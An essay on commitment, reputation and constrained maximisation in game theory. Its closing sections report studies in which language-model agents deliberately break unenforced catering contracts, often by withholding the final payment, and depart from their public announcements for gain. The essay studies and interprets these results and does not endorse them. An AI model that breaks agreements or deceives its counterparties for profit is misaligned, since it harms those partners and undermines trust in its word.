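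With the traders' payoffs this is $1/(1+d)$. If partners notice half of all breaches, $\delta$ must be at least 0.67, and if they notice one in ten, it must be at least 0.91. A constrained maximiser who expects her partner to cooperate doesn't make this calculation, because she keeps agreements even when nobody would find out.

In the cases so far, punishing has also been the punisher's best reply. Often it isn't, for instance when a trader would have to spend a week taking a cheat to court. A maximiser will do this only if it deters enough later cheats or brings some other benefit. Bowles and Gintis, in *Evolution of Strong Reciprocity*, argue that groups of people maintain cooperation because many members are disposed to punish violators even when doing so lowers their own fitness relative to the rest of the group.

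An earlier paper with the same title, *Evolution of Strong Reciprocity* (1998), models how such people could survive. In the model, groups occasionally ostracise members who break norms. Reciprocators are ostracised too, but less often, because they break norms less often. This is enough to keep them in the population, even though non-reciprocators do better when the two interact. Non-reciprocators also survive, making up about 40 percent of the population in one simulation.

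### How a maximiser earns a committed agent's reputation

Mailath illustrates reputation with a firm that serves a series of customers, each of whom buys once. The firm chooses high or low effort, while the customer chooses an expensive or a cheap product without seeing the effort first. Each cell gives the firm's payoff and then the customer's:

| | Expensive | Cheap |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
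| Low effort | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The customer prefers the expensive product if high effort is more likely than low. The firm would get 2 if it could visibly commit to high effort, but it gets 1 in a single round without commitment. When the firm plays many rounds, its past effort is public and $\delta$ is at least 1/2, there is an equilibrium in which it averages 2. There is also one in which customers always expect low effort, the firm always chooses it, and the firm averages 1.

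Now suppose customers think it possible, however unlikely, that this firm makes high effort in every round no matter what. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved that the bad equilibrium then disappears if the firm is patient enough. In every equilibrium, an ordinary firm's payoff exceeds a bound that approaches its Stackelberg payoff as $\delta$ approaches 1. (They count only commitments without randomising, so the Stackelberg payoff here is 2.)

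Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, gives a short proof. Let $\mu$ be the customers' probability that the firm is committed, and $\pi$ the probability they give to high effort in the next round. A committed firm is certain to make high effort, so if customers see high effort, Bayes' rule gives

$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \frac{\mu}{\pi}.$$

A customer buys the cheap product only if $\pi$ is at most 1/2. If the firm then makes high effort, $\mu$ at least doubles. Because $\mu$ can't exceed 1, it can double at most six times if it starts at 1 percent, so a firm that always makes high effort will meet at most six customers who buy the cheap product. More generally, if customers give their best reply to high effort whenever $\pi$ is above $\bar\pi$, the number of rounds in which they don't is at most $\ln \mu_0 / \ln \bar\pi$ for such a firm, where $\mu_0$ is the starting value of $\mu$.

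In the worst case, the doubtful customers all come first. The firm gets 0 from each of $k$ doubters and 2 from everyone after that, which is worth $2\delta^k$ on average per round. An ordinary firm could always choose to do this, so no equilibrium can give it less:

| Starting chance that the firm is committed | Most doubtful rounds | Bound at $\delta = 0.9$ | at $\delta = 0.95$ | at $\delta = 0.99$ |
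|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6 | 1.06 | 1.47 | 1.88 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 0.77 | 1.26 | 1.83 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 19 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 1.65 |

A lower bound on the firm's payoff is uninformative if it is below 1, because the firm can get at least 1 by always choosing low effort. But a patient firm does nearly as well as if it could commit openly, even when customers trust it very little at first.

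This firm is an act-by-act maximiser that copies a committed one. A firm that really is committed has to win over the same doubtful customers, and it gains nothing extra from being sincere unless customers can detect that sincerity before they see the firm's record. If customers are certain that no firm is ever committed, $\mu$ starts at zero and stays there, so maximisers can build this kind of reputation only when people believe that committed agents might exist.

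The result depends on customers who care only about today. A patient opponent may not give her best reply to what she expects today, because she also cares how her reply will affect later rounds. A lecture from Northwestern University (2023) presents an extreme example by Cripps and Thomas. Two players each get 1 if they choose Top and Left, and 0 otherwise, so their interests are identical. There is some chance that the first player is committed to Top. If that chance is small enough and the players are equally and sufficiently patient, the first player gets almost nothing in some equilibria. *Reputation in perturbed repeated games* finds a lower bound for patient players facing each other, but it is generally lower than Levine and Fudenberg's.

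To build a reputation, an agent also needs others to see how it acts. If all customers stay away from a restaurant, it can't show how well it would have cooked. Levine and Fudenberg therefore modify their result for games in which the players don't move at the same time. Long records are less important. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (Pei, 2022) studies a class of games in which each customer sees only how often the firm took each action in the last few rounds. In these games, a patient firm can still secure roughly its commitment payoff in every equilibrium, even if customers can look back only one round.

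### Why reputations fade

Customers often see a firm's results but have to guess at the effort behind them. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson study such a firm in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (2003). For example, a restaurant might serve a good meal 80 percent of the time with high effort and 40 percent of the time with low effort. Customers know the history of good and bad meals but never see the effort.

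At first, reputation is even more valuable here than when effort is public. If everyone knows that the cook is an ordinary maximiser, she can average at most 2 − (1 − 0.8)/(0.8 − 0.4) = 1.5, because even a diligent cook has bad nights, and customers must sometimes punish her for them to keep her diligent. If customers think she may be committed, and she is patient enough, she can expect to average close to 2.

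But this doesn't last. Cripps and colleagues prove that if the restaurant is in fact ordinary, its customers will almost surely find out eventually. Suppose they are 99.9 percent sure that the restaurant is committed, and think an ordinary one would always make low effort. A bad meal is three times as likely with low effort, so one bad meal cuts the odds of commitment from 999 to 1 to 333 to 1. The customers are still 99.7 percent sure, so the cook has lost almost nothing and will start to make low effort on some evenings. Yet 18 such evenings would typically produce about 7 good meals and 11 bad ones, which would bring the odds down to 0.72 to 1. In equilibrium she need not slack this often, but as long as she behaves differently from a committed cook, customers will eventually learn from her record that she isn't one.

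When effort is public, a single lapse reveals that a firm isn't committed to making it, and the fear of this can keep an ordinary firm making the effort for ever. Reputations fade when lapses are easy to mistake for bad luck, unless the conduct is what an ordinary firm would choose in a single round anyway, since it then has no temptation to lapse.

This is consistent with Levine and Fudenberg's bound, which measures the firm's prospects at the start, when rounds far in the future count for little. But it means that which agent does better depends on when one looks. A critic who visits after many years will find the committed restaurant full and the ordinary one distrusted. At the opening, however, the ordinary owner expected to do at least as well by her own standards, because she could have copied the committed owner for ever and chose something she liked at least as much.

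Cripps and colleagues suggest that a reputation lasts only if something keeps renewing people's uncertainty about who they are dealing with. For example, if restaurants sometimes change hands without notice, customers can never be certain who is cooking, so the owner has to keep proving herself.

### Simulated populations

Researchers use evolutionary models to find out which kinds of agent multiply when the successful ones leave more copies. In *Artificial Morality*, Danielson built players for a tournament of games like the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. According to Philipps, these players were programs written in Prolog that could recognise each other's strategies and met in single encounters. This is Gauthier's setting with complete transparency. One difficulty, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, is that two programs that each try to work out the other's move before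 choosing their own can run in a loop and never move.

With the traders' payoffs, as with the armed neighbours', constrained maximisers do better than straightforward ones only while they outnumber unconditional cooperators. While straightforward maximisers are around, unconditional cooperators do worse than constrained maximisers and decline over the generations. Once the straightforward maximisers are gone, constrained maximisers and unconditional cooperators both get 3 from everybody, so unconditional cooperators can become common again by chance. If they come to outnumber the constrained maximisers, a new straightforward maximiser will flourish.

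Danielson's reciprocal cooperators exploit unconditional cooperators just as straightforward maximisers do, but they also cooperate with one another, so they do better than straightforward maximisers in any mixture. The unconditional cooperators disappear first, followed by the straightforward maximisers. Gauthier called such an agent a moral monster and compared the process to a farmer killing all his rabbits to starve the foxes. Philipps thinks the comparison with real people shows that the attempt to derive morality from rationality has failed, but this objection concerns the agent's morals and doesn't change its payoffs.

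Success in the prisoner's dilemma doesn't carry over to every game. Philipps observes that the players who prosper in Chicken are bullies, who give way to tough players and are tough with soft ones. In *Competition among cooperators*, Danielson (2002) later modelled different reciprocal strategies competing across several games. Reciprocity was necessary for the best level of cooperation but not sufficient. Some populations went through unstable cycles, and in others hierarchies formed as cooperators exploited fellow cooperators.

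Topper's simulation weakens the assumption of transparency. Its 10,000 agents are divided equally among defectors, unconditional cooperators and agents who use functional decision theory. They meet in random pairs to play one-shot prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs of 10, 7, 4 and 1. Before moving, each agent gets a signal of its partner's type that is right 90 percent of the time. Defectors stand in for causal decision theorists, who would defect whatever the signal. The functional agents turn out to cooperate only when the signal indicates that their partner is functional too.

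In the first generation, functional agents score an average of 6.8, defectors 6.1 and unconditional cooperators 3.1. After every 100 games, 1 percent of the agents reproduce and 1 percent die, with odds that depend on their scores, and 0.1 percent switch to a random type. Functional agents spread through the population. They also do well in six runs with randomly chosen payoffs.

The signal has to be good enough. Let $p$ be its accuracy, and $q$ the probability that the other agent is functional when the signal says so. Two functional agents gain 3 each if both get the right signal, and in every other case cooperating costs an agent 3. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile only when

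$$pq > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

In a population split equally between functional agents and defectors, this requires a signal that is right about 64 percent of the time. That fits well with Topper's runs, in which functional agents always defected and had no advantage when the signal was right 60 percent of the time or less, and began to take over at about 65 percent.

Functional agents had more trouble when they started as a tenth of the population. At that share, they earn 4.14 on average and defectors 4.03, so selection hardly favours them. Topper found that they took over if there was mutation, but that without it defectors still outnumbered them by about nine to one. Mutation raises their share from this starting point whatever they earn. In a population of two types, random switching alone would raise it from 10 percent to about 41 percent over the run's 1,500 generations. So this result doesn't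 show that a small group of functional agents can take over by earning more than defectors.

Topper ran a similar contest for transparent Newcomb, in which agents face a predictor instead of each other. When the predictor was right 99 percent of the time, functional agents took over even if the population began with none, because mutation soon introduced some. They don't need partners of their own kind here, because the predictor rewards each of them separately.

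### Agents that look committed and aren't

Topper's model has no agents that look functional and defect. Suppose we add some of these mimics, and they produce exactly the same signals as functional agents. A functional agent that cooperates on a favourable signal averages 6.7 against its own kind and 1.3 against a mimic. A mimic averages 9.4 against functional agents and 4 against other mimics. In any mixture of the two, mimics average 2.7 more, so they multiply. Once they make up more than 44 percent of the population, $pq$ falls below 1/2 and functional agents stop cooperating. Everyone then gets 4, the same as in a population of only defectors.

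So commitment can survive in this setting only if it is hard to fake. The economist Robert Frank thinks that emotions make it hard to fake. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, points out that blushing at one's own lies is embarrassing, but being known as someone who blushes is a great advantage in situations that require trust. In Frank's model, if tastes developed to solve such problems, people would have tastes that bind them to acts that will later seem unattractive. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason*, summarises Frank's later book as saying that guilt restrains people when they would gain by cheating, and anger makes them punish cheats when they lose more than they gain by doing so.

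A blush is hard to fake if guilt causes both the blush and the honesty. Someone born without guilt would be free to cheat but would not blush. If the blush and the honesty have separate causes, a mutation can remove the honesty and leave the blush, and people who blush but cheat will appear.

Frank's honest people might just be maximisers who dislike guilt, like the traveller who would feel too bad to cheat the driver. *Emotions as strategic signals* argues instead that Frank's theory amounts to Gauthier's constrained maximisation and is therefore open to philosophers' damaging criticisms of Gauthier. It also examines how much of the theory could survive without its game-theoretic model.

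Even if people can detect every mimic, they may not always bother. Suppose checking a partner in the traders' dilemma always reveals a cheat but takes 0.1 off the checker's payoff. When a cooperator meets a cheat, checking raises the cooperator's payoff from 0 to 1 before that deduction, so it is worthwhile only if more than one partner in ten is a cheat. When cheats are rarer than that, cooperators stop checking and cheats prosper. When they are more common, cooperators check and cheats get only 1. The population therefore settles at about 10 percent cheats rather than none.

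### When commitment pays

In the traders' dilemma, the benefit of keeping commitments depends on how patient the agents are, how often partners notice breaches and which kinds of agent meet. If $\delta$ is 0.9 and partners notice half of all breaches, two maximisers can cooperate because $\delta$ is above the threshold of 0.67. An agent who would also keep agreements in secret then only gives up some chances to gain by cheating. If partners notice only one breach in twenty, the threshold rises to 0.95 and maximisers can't sustain cooperation. They each get 1 a month, while two constrained maximisers who recognise each other each get 3.

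In that second case, whether it is better to be a constrained maximiser depends on the rest of the population. If half the population are constrained maximisers, Gauthier's condition for single encounters, with these payoffs, is that they must be more than 2.5 times as likely to recognise one another as to be exploited by a straightforward maximiser. If only a tenth are, they must be more than 6.5 times as likely. The condition becomes harder to meet as more straightforward maximisers successfully pass as constrained ones.

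An agent therefore gains more from being committed when people can easily judge each other's character, and less when they can easily see each other's conduct, because maximisers then have to behave well too. Commitment does best when people can judge character but can't check conduct, the future is too short or too heavily discounted for retaliation to matter, and there are enough other committed agents to deal with. Other committed agents aren't needed if the other party is someone like the driver in the desert, who rewards a trustworthy traveller even if she is the only one.

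## What do people and AI systems do when breaking a commitment pays?

Whether commitment pays depends partly on how well people can judge a stranger's character. Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan measured this in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993). Strangers talked in groups of three for up to half an hour. Each then privately chose whether to cooperate with each of the other two in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and predicted what they would do. Players cooperated in about 74 percent of their choices. Their predictions of cooperation were right 81 percent of the time and their predictions of defection 57 percent of the time. Random predictions of defection would have been right 26 percent of the time.

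These figures imply that players expected cooperation from about 89 percent of those who cooperated and 60 percent of those who defected. If two cooperators judge each other independently, they will both trust each other about 79 percent of the time. Gauthier's ratio $p/q$ is then 0.79/0.60, or about 1.3. With 74 percent constrained maximisers, the ratio has to exceed 2.35 for commitment to be the better strategy under the armed neighbours' payoffs, but only 1.17 if mutual cooperation is worth 0.9 and mutual defection 0.1. So half an hour of conversation seems to make people translucent enough for commitment to be worthwhile, but only when mutual cooperation is worth much more than mutual defection. The comparison is rough, because some of the cooperators may have been willing to cooperate with anybody.

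People may keep a promise because they would feel guilty about disappointing someone who relies on it, or because they gave their word. Christoph Vanberg separated these explanations in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008). Pairs of players talked, and then one was picked at random to decide whether to be generous to the other at a cost. In some cases Vanberg swapped the partners after the conversation. The deciding player knew about the swap and could see what someone else had promised the new partner. The new partner didn't know about the swap, and so expected just as much as if it hadn't happened. Players kept their own promises more often than they honoured promises someone else had made.

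The recipient's expectations therefore can't fully explain why people keep promises. But an act-by-act maximiser who dislikes breaking her word would make the same choice as an agent with an internal commitment, so the result fits both equally well.

### Do people keep to their own plans?

Hey and Lotito (2007), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, studied decisions that involved no other player, only a person's own later choices. Fifty students at the University of York faced twelve decision trees with prizes of up to 150 pounds. In one tree, a student who entered had a 75 percent chance of getting nothing, and otherwise chose between 30 pounds for sure and an 80 percent chance of 50 pounds. She could instead decline to enter and keep a lottery ticket slightly better than entering and taking the 30 pounds. If her preference between the two later options would reverse once she reached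 them, her choices show whether she is naive, sophisticated or resolute, as in McClennen's similar game.

The students also bid for the right to play each tree. Naive and resolute students should bid the same for this tree, because both expect to gamble, while a sophisticated student should bid less. Hey and Lotito needed bids as well as choices because people asked the same question twice give a different answer roughly 25 to 35 percent of the time. The three types differ only among people who do not maximise expected utility. Most of the students were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive than resolute, and very few were sophisticated.

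*Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?* (Hey and Panaccione, 2009) reports a simpler experiment with a different result. Each player, in Rome, divided 40 euros between Left and Right. A random draw picked one side, and the player lost the money on the other. The player then divided the remaining money between two further options. A second draw picked one of these, and the money on it became the player's winnings for that round. Everyone played 27 rounds with different odds and received the winnings from one round chosen at random.

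In one round, Left had a 60 percent chance. After Left, the odds of the two further options were 70 to 30, and after Right they were 60 to 40. Suppose a player has logarithmic utility and is an optimist, who replaces the chance of the worse outcome by its square, so that 30 percent counts as 9. If she applies the same rule to the four final outcomes at the start, ranked from worst to best, her choices in euros depend on her type:

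| | Puts on Left | Division after Left wins |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute | 30.1 | 26.5 and 3.6 |
| Naive | 30.1 | 27.4 and 2.7 |
| Sophisticated | 30.1 | 27.4 and 2.7 |
| Myopic | 33.6 | 30.6 and 3.0 |

Hey and Panaccione added the myopic player, who treats the first division as if it were the last. The resolute player differs from the naive one only by 90 cents in the second division. Naive and sophisticated players make the same choices here because their utility is logarithmic, so the experiment can tell them apart only when a player's utility is not logarithmic.

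Hey and Panaccione fitted a model of this kind to each player's choices and found that most were resolute, a significant minority were sophisticated, and few were naive or myopic. The journal version, *Dynamic decision making* (2011), reports the same pattern. Differences between the tasks may explain part of the difference from the York result. In York, a student who abandoned her plan swapped a whole gamble for a sure sum, while in Rome a player could depart from her plan by moving a little money between the two options. The players in Rome also made their second decision soon after the first, so they had little time to change their minds.

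Both experiments inferred people's plans from a model of their preferences. Classifying someone as resolute also does not settle which reading of McClennen fits her, because both readings predict the same choices in these games.

In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (2025), Rawley Heimer, Zwetelina Iliewa and colleagues used experiments and brokerage records to compare people's plans with their behaviour. People accepted a risk intending to continue after gains and stop after losses, but then tended to cash in gains early and keep gambling after losses, as naive agents do. However, more people accepted the risk when they could bind themselves to their plan, which suggests that some foresaw abandoning it and would otherwise have stayed out, as sophisticated agents do.

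People can also depart from a plan because of how they revise their beliefs. *Dynamic decision making under ambiguity* describes an experiment with unknown odds in which the data rule out Bayesian updating for more than half of the participants.

### Contracts that nobody enforces

People increasingly use language models, which are AI systems that read and write text, as agents. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested how these models carry out a contract when they could gain by breaking it. In the paper's simulation, ContractSim, a customer pays a caterer in six separate weeks, and the caterer buys ingredients and delivers food in the five weeks between them. Nobody enforces the contract, and the two parties cannot renegotiate it.

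Sajja and colleagues compare the models with three idealised agents. Write $\omega$ for the contract, $\pi_i$ for the policy of agent $i$, $\pi_{-i}$ for its partner's and $u_i$ for the agent's utility. A *rational complier* (RC) does as well as it can while keeping the contract:

$$\pi_i^{RC} \in \arg\max_{\pi_i} E\big[u_i \mid \omega, \pi_i, \pi_{-i}^{ref}\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad P_{sat}\big(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^{ref}\big) \ge 1-\varepsilon.$$

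Here $\pi_{-i}^{ref}$ is a partner who keeps the contract, and $P_{sat}$ is the probability that the two policies together satisfy its terms. The complier tolerates a small chance $\varepsilon$ of failure, set at 5 percent, because prices can rise and ingredients can spoil. A *rational exploiter* (RE) has no such constraint, and chooses its best reply to a complier:

$$\pi_i^{RE} \in \arg\max_{\pi_i} E\big[u_i \mid \omega, \pi_i, \pi_{-i}^{RC}\big].$$

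In ContractSim, the exploiter simply pays or delivers nothing. A *rational conditional complier* (RCC) keeps the contract until it sees its partner break it, and from then on makes its best reply to an exploiter, which here means that it also stops:

$$\pi_i^{RCC} = \begin{cases} \pi_i^{RC} & \text{if it has seen no breach,} \\ BR_i\big(\pi_{-i}^{RE}\big) & \text{if it has seen one.}\end{cases}$$

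The complier and the conditional complier are both committed agents. The exploiter maximises utility, but it assumes that its partner will comply whatever happens, and it does badly as a customer when that assumption is wrong.

### How often the models broke their contracts

Sajja and colleagues ran 4,860 games with 180 ready-made contracts. In 3,240 of them, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash or GPT-5.6 Sol played one of the roles, and the idealised agents played each other in the rest. When the partner was a conditional complier, the results were:

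| | Breaks first as customer | Customer's utility | Breaks first as caterer | Caterer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 347.1 | 42% | 53.9 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44% | 355.8 | 16% | 40.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 366.1 | 29% | 54.7 |
| Conditional complier | 0% | 343.8 | 3% | 49.0 |
| Exploiter | 100% | 200.0 | 100% | 56.3 |

The exploiting customer gains nothing from its contract. It withholds the first payment, the caterer then delivers nothing, and the customer keeps its budget of 200 dollars, as it would have with no deal. The exploiting caterer does better because it receives one payment before its first delivery is due. As the customer, GPT-5.6 Sol typically made every payment except the last, which falls due after all the food has arrived. A well-informed act-by-act maximiser should treat this partner the same way, paying only while the caterer can still retaliate.

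One contract shows how the temptation arises. The caterer must deliver two pizzas, two pastas and two soups in each production week, and the customer pays 62, 68, 12, 31, 1 and 6 dollars. When the fourth delivery is due, the caterer has received 173 of the 180 dollars. If it has no ingredients in stock, those for the last two deliveries cost at least 32 dollars and only 7 dollars of payments remain, so it is at least 25 dollars better off if it stops. If it delivers everything, the customer can still gain 6 dollars by withholding the last payment. Each of them is then in the position of the traveller at the cash machine. Sajja and colleagues report the reasoning of a Claude Opus 5 caterer that delivered until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredients, and then deliberately stopped.

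In the environments with random prices and losses, the models broke contracts about as often when a careful agent had a 95 percent chance of satisfying the terms as when it had a 55 percent chance, so harsh terms were not the main cause of the breaches. Sajja and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, read the reasoning accompanying each first breach. It classed about 94 percent of the customers' breaches as deliberate, but only 56 percent of the caterers'. When Gemini 3.6 Flash breached as caterer, it had usually meant to comply but ran out of ingredients or cash. These labels come from a single pass by one model, and 63 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 162 breaches as customer had no usable reasoning.

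The models mostly stopped cooperating with exploiters, though not always at once. As caterers for a customer who never paid, Claude Opus 5 lost 19.6 dollars on average and Gemini 3.6 Flash lost 11.4 before they stopped buying ingredients, while GPT-5.6 Sol lost nothing. When the customer was an unconditional complier, who kept paying whatever happened, an exploiting caterer made 145.4 dollars, while none of the models made more than 64.1. The models had no information showing that this customer would never retaliate.

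In a separate part of the study, the models negotiated their own contracts. They reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but 15 percent of the agreements left at least one side worse off than no deal. Without prompting, the models never specified what should happen if a delivery fell short, even in environments where shortfalls were likely, so their contracts were rigid rather than contingent.

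### Would a resolute agent have kept these contracts?

Sajja and colleagues defend compliance by appeal to resolute choice. Suppose a partner must decide whether to sign, and the agent will then either comply or exploit. Let $R$ be the payoff to each when both comply, $T$ the agent's payoff if it exploits, $S$ the partner's payoff if it is exploited, and $N$ what each gets with no deal. Marking the partner's payoffs with a prime, the argument assumes that

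$$R > N, \qquad R' > N' > S',$$

and that the partner can see the agent's plan before signing. If the agent plans to comply, the partner signs and the agent gets $R$. If the agent plans to exploit, the partner refuses and the agent gets $N$. Complying is therefore the better plan, even though $T$ is at least as high as $R$ once the partner has signed. This is Parfit's hitchhiker with a driver who never misreads anyone.

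In a second version of the argument, the partner can also cheat. Complying only if the partner complies is then an optimal plan, provided that retaliation would leave a cheating partner worse off than complying would have. Unconditional compliance would give the partner a reason to cheat.

The argument has a gap, which Sajja and colleagues acknowledge. It applies only if the exploited partner would have preferred no deal, and a partner may still prefer a deal with a small breach to no deal. This matters for the breach GPT-5.6 Sol usually committed. As a customer, it gained an average of 22.3 dollars more than the conditional complier, while a caterer whose customer complies makes about 49 dollars. If the customer's extra gain is all money withheld from the caterer, the caterer still makes about 27 dollars. In that case, an average caterer would have signed even if it had foreseen the breach,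 so resolute choice gives this customer no reason to make the last payment.

The models also could not benefit from being trustworthy, because their partners were programs that accepted the contract automatically and could not detect a plan to break it. In Gauthier's terms, the models were not translucent, so breaking the contract at the right moment was both the best policy and the best act.

### What the instructions asked for

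Under the basic instructions, each model's priority was to maximise its own utility or profit, with no mention of dealings beyond the one contract. High breach rates therefore partly reflect models following their instructions. The experiment cannot measure the losses that a habit of breaking contracts would cause over time, because nobody could refuse to deal again with a model that had broken one.

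The payoffs do allow a rough estimate of that cost. Suppose the same two parties could make such contracts again and again, and one breach would end their dealings for good. If a customer gets 343.8 by complying, 366.1 by breaking the contract as GPT-5.6 Sol did, and 200 without a deal, the usual condition for cooperation gives

$$\delta \ge \frac{366.1 - 343.8}{366.1 - 200} \approx 0.13.$$

Even a selfish customer would then keep the contract unless it valued the next contract less than about an eighth as much as this one. The models gained little by breaking contracts compared with what having a contract was worth.

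Sajja and colleagues then reran the games with an added instruction. In one version, they told the models not to break the contract first, and to plan ahead so that they would not be forced to. In another, they told the models that they were in a repeated game and might lose future contracts if they broke this one. These instructions reduced breach rates to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent. A general reminder to plan ahead under uncertainty did not significantly reduce breaches. With both the ban and the warning about future contracts, the customers' utility fell towards the conditional complier's level, and the caterers' profit fell well below it.

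Neither effect is evidence of internal commitment. The warning about future contracts gives an agent that maximises utility at each decision a reason to comply, and it worked even though no later contract followed. The ban adds a second aim, much as guilt adds to the traveller's reasons for paying. Testing whether a model follows through in the sense philosophers dispute would require letting it adopt a plan, leaving its aims unchanged, and observing what it does when deviating would serve those aims better.

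The results also depended on how the task was described. Sajja and colleagues rewrote one environment, a catering contract, as a hotel-cleaning contract and as a contract for hosting AI models. They kept the structure the same but multiplied all sums by 100 or 1,000. Across both roles and all partners, Claude Opus 5 broke the contract first in 32 percent of the eligible catering games, 44 percent of the hotel games and 57 percent of the hosting games. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose from 58 percent in catering to 70 percent in hosting, while Gemini 3.6 Flash's hardly changed. A perfect maximiser would have behaved identically in all three settings, because multiplying every payoff by the same number does not change which act has the highest expected utility.

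### Announcements in one-shot games

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in six games with three to five players. Each model received an instruction to maximise its outcome, along with its own public announcement of what it would do and the other players' announcements. It then chose its action in private. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6 percent of cases on average, ranging from 29 percent for Qwen3-30B to 68 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.

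Shi and colleagues sort these deviations by their effects, assuming that everyone else does as announced. The last column gives the average rate among cases where the model had an opportunity for that kind of deviation:

| Kind of deviation | Effect on the model's payoff | Effect on the group | Rate when available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | better | no worse | 72.9% |
| Selfish | better | worse | 38.4% |
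| Altruistic | no better | better | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | no better | no better | 19.3% |

In one game, every player loses 5 dollars unless somebody volunteers, in which case volunteers get nothing and the others get 1 dollar. If two players have announced that they will volunteer, one of them can back out and gain a dollar without harming the group, which is a win-win deviation. In another game, three diners split a bill equally. A diner who announced a cheap dish but orders an expensive one deviates selfishly, because she gains 3 dollars' worth of enjoyment after paying her share, while each of the others pays 2 dollars more.

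The overall rate of 56.6 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how often a player who ignores its own announcement would depart from it. Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements themselves and covered every possible one equally, so such a player would depart half the time in the three games with two options and five times in six in the three games with six options, which averages 66.7 percent. GPT-5-mini's rate was exactly 66.7 percent. It also took nearly every win-win opportunity, so it behaved very much like an act-by-act maximiser that ignored the announcement. A player who chose at random would have the same overall rate but would miss many of those opportunities.

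A model that rarely breaks its commitments may be honest, or it may fail to work out which act is best. Either explanation could apply to Qwen3-30B, which almost always did as it had announced in two of the games with six options but also missed many deviations that would have made it better off without harming the group.

Shi and colleagues argue that models that depart from announcements assigned to them would probably depart from their own too. Vanberg's experiment is a reason to be cautious about this inference, because people in it treated their own promises differently from promises someone else had made. The model also didn't adopt the assigned announcement as its own plan, so ignoring it is not quite a failure to follow through.

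Shi and colleagues also used GPT-5.1 to rate the reasoning behind 20,428 deviations for signs that the player knew it was breaking a promise. For most models, the majority of deviations scored low, often because the reasoning never mentioned the announcement. Shi and colleagues interpret this as unreflective payoff-seeking rather than deliberate deception, though they note that written reasoning may leave things out. In ContractSim, by contrast, most of the customers' breaches with usable reasoning were deliberate. The contract there set out exactly what each side owed, so a model deciding whether to pay had to consider what it had agreed to.
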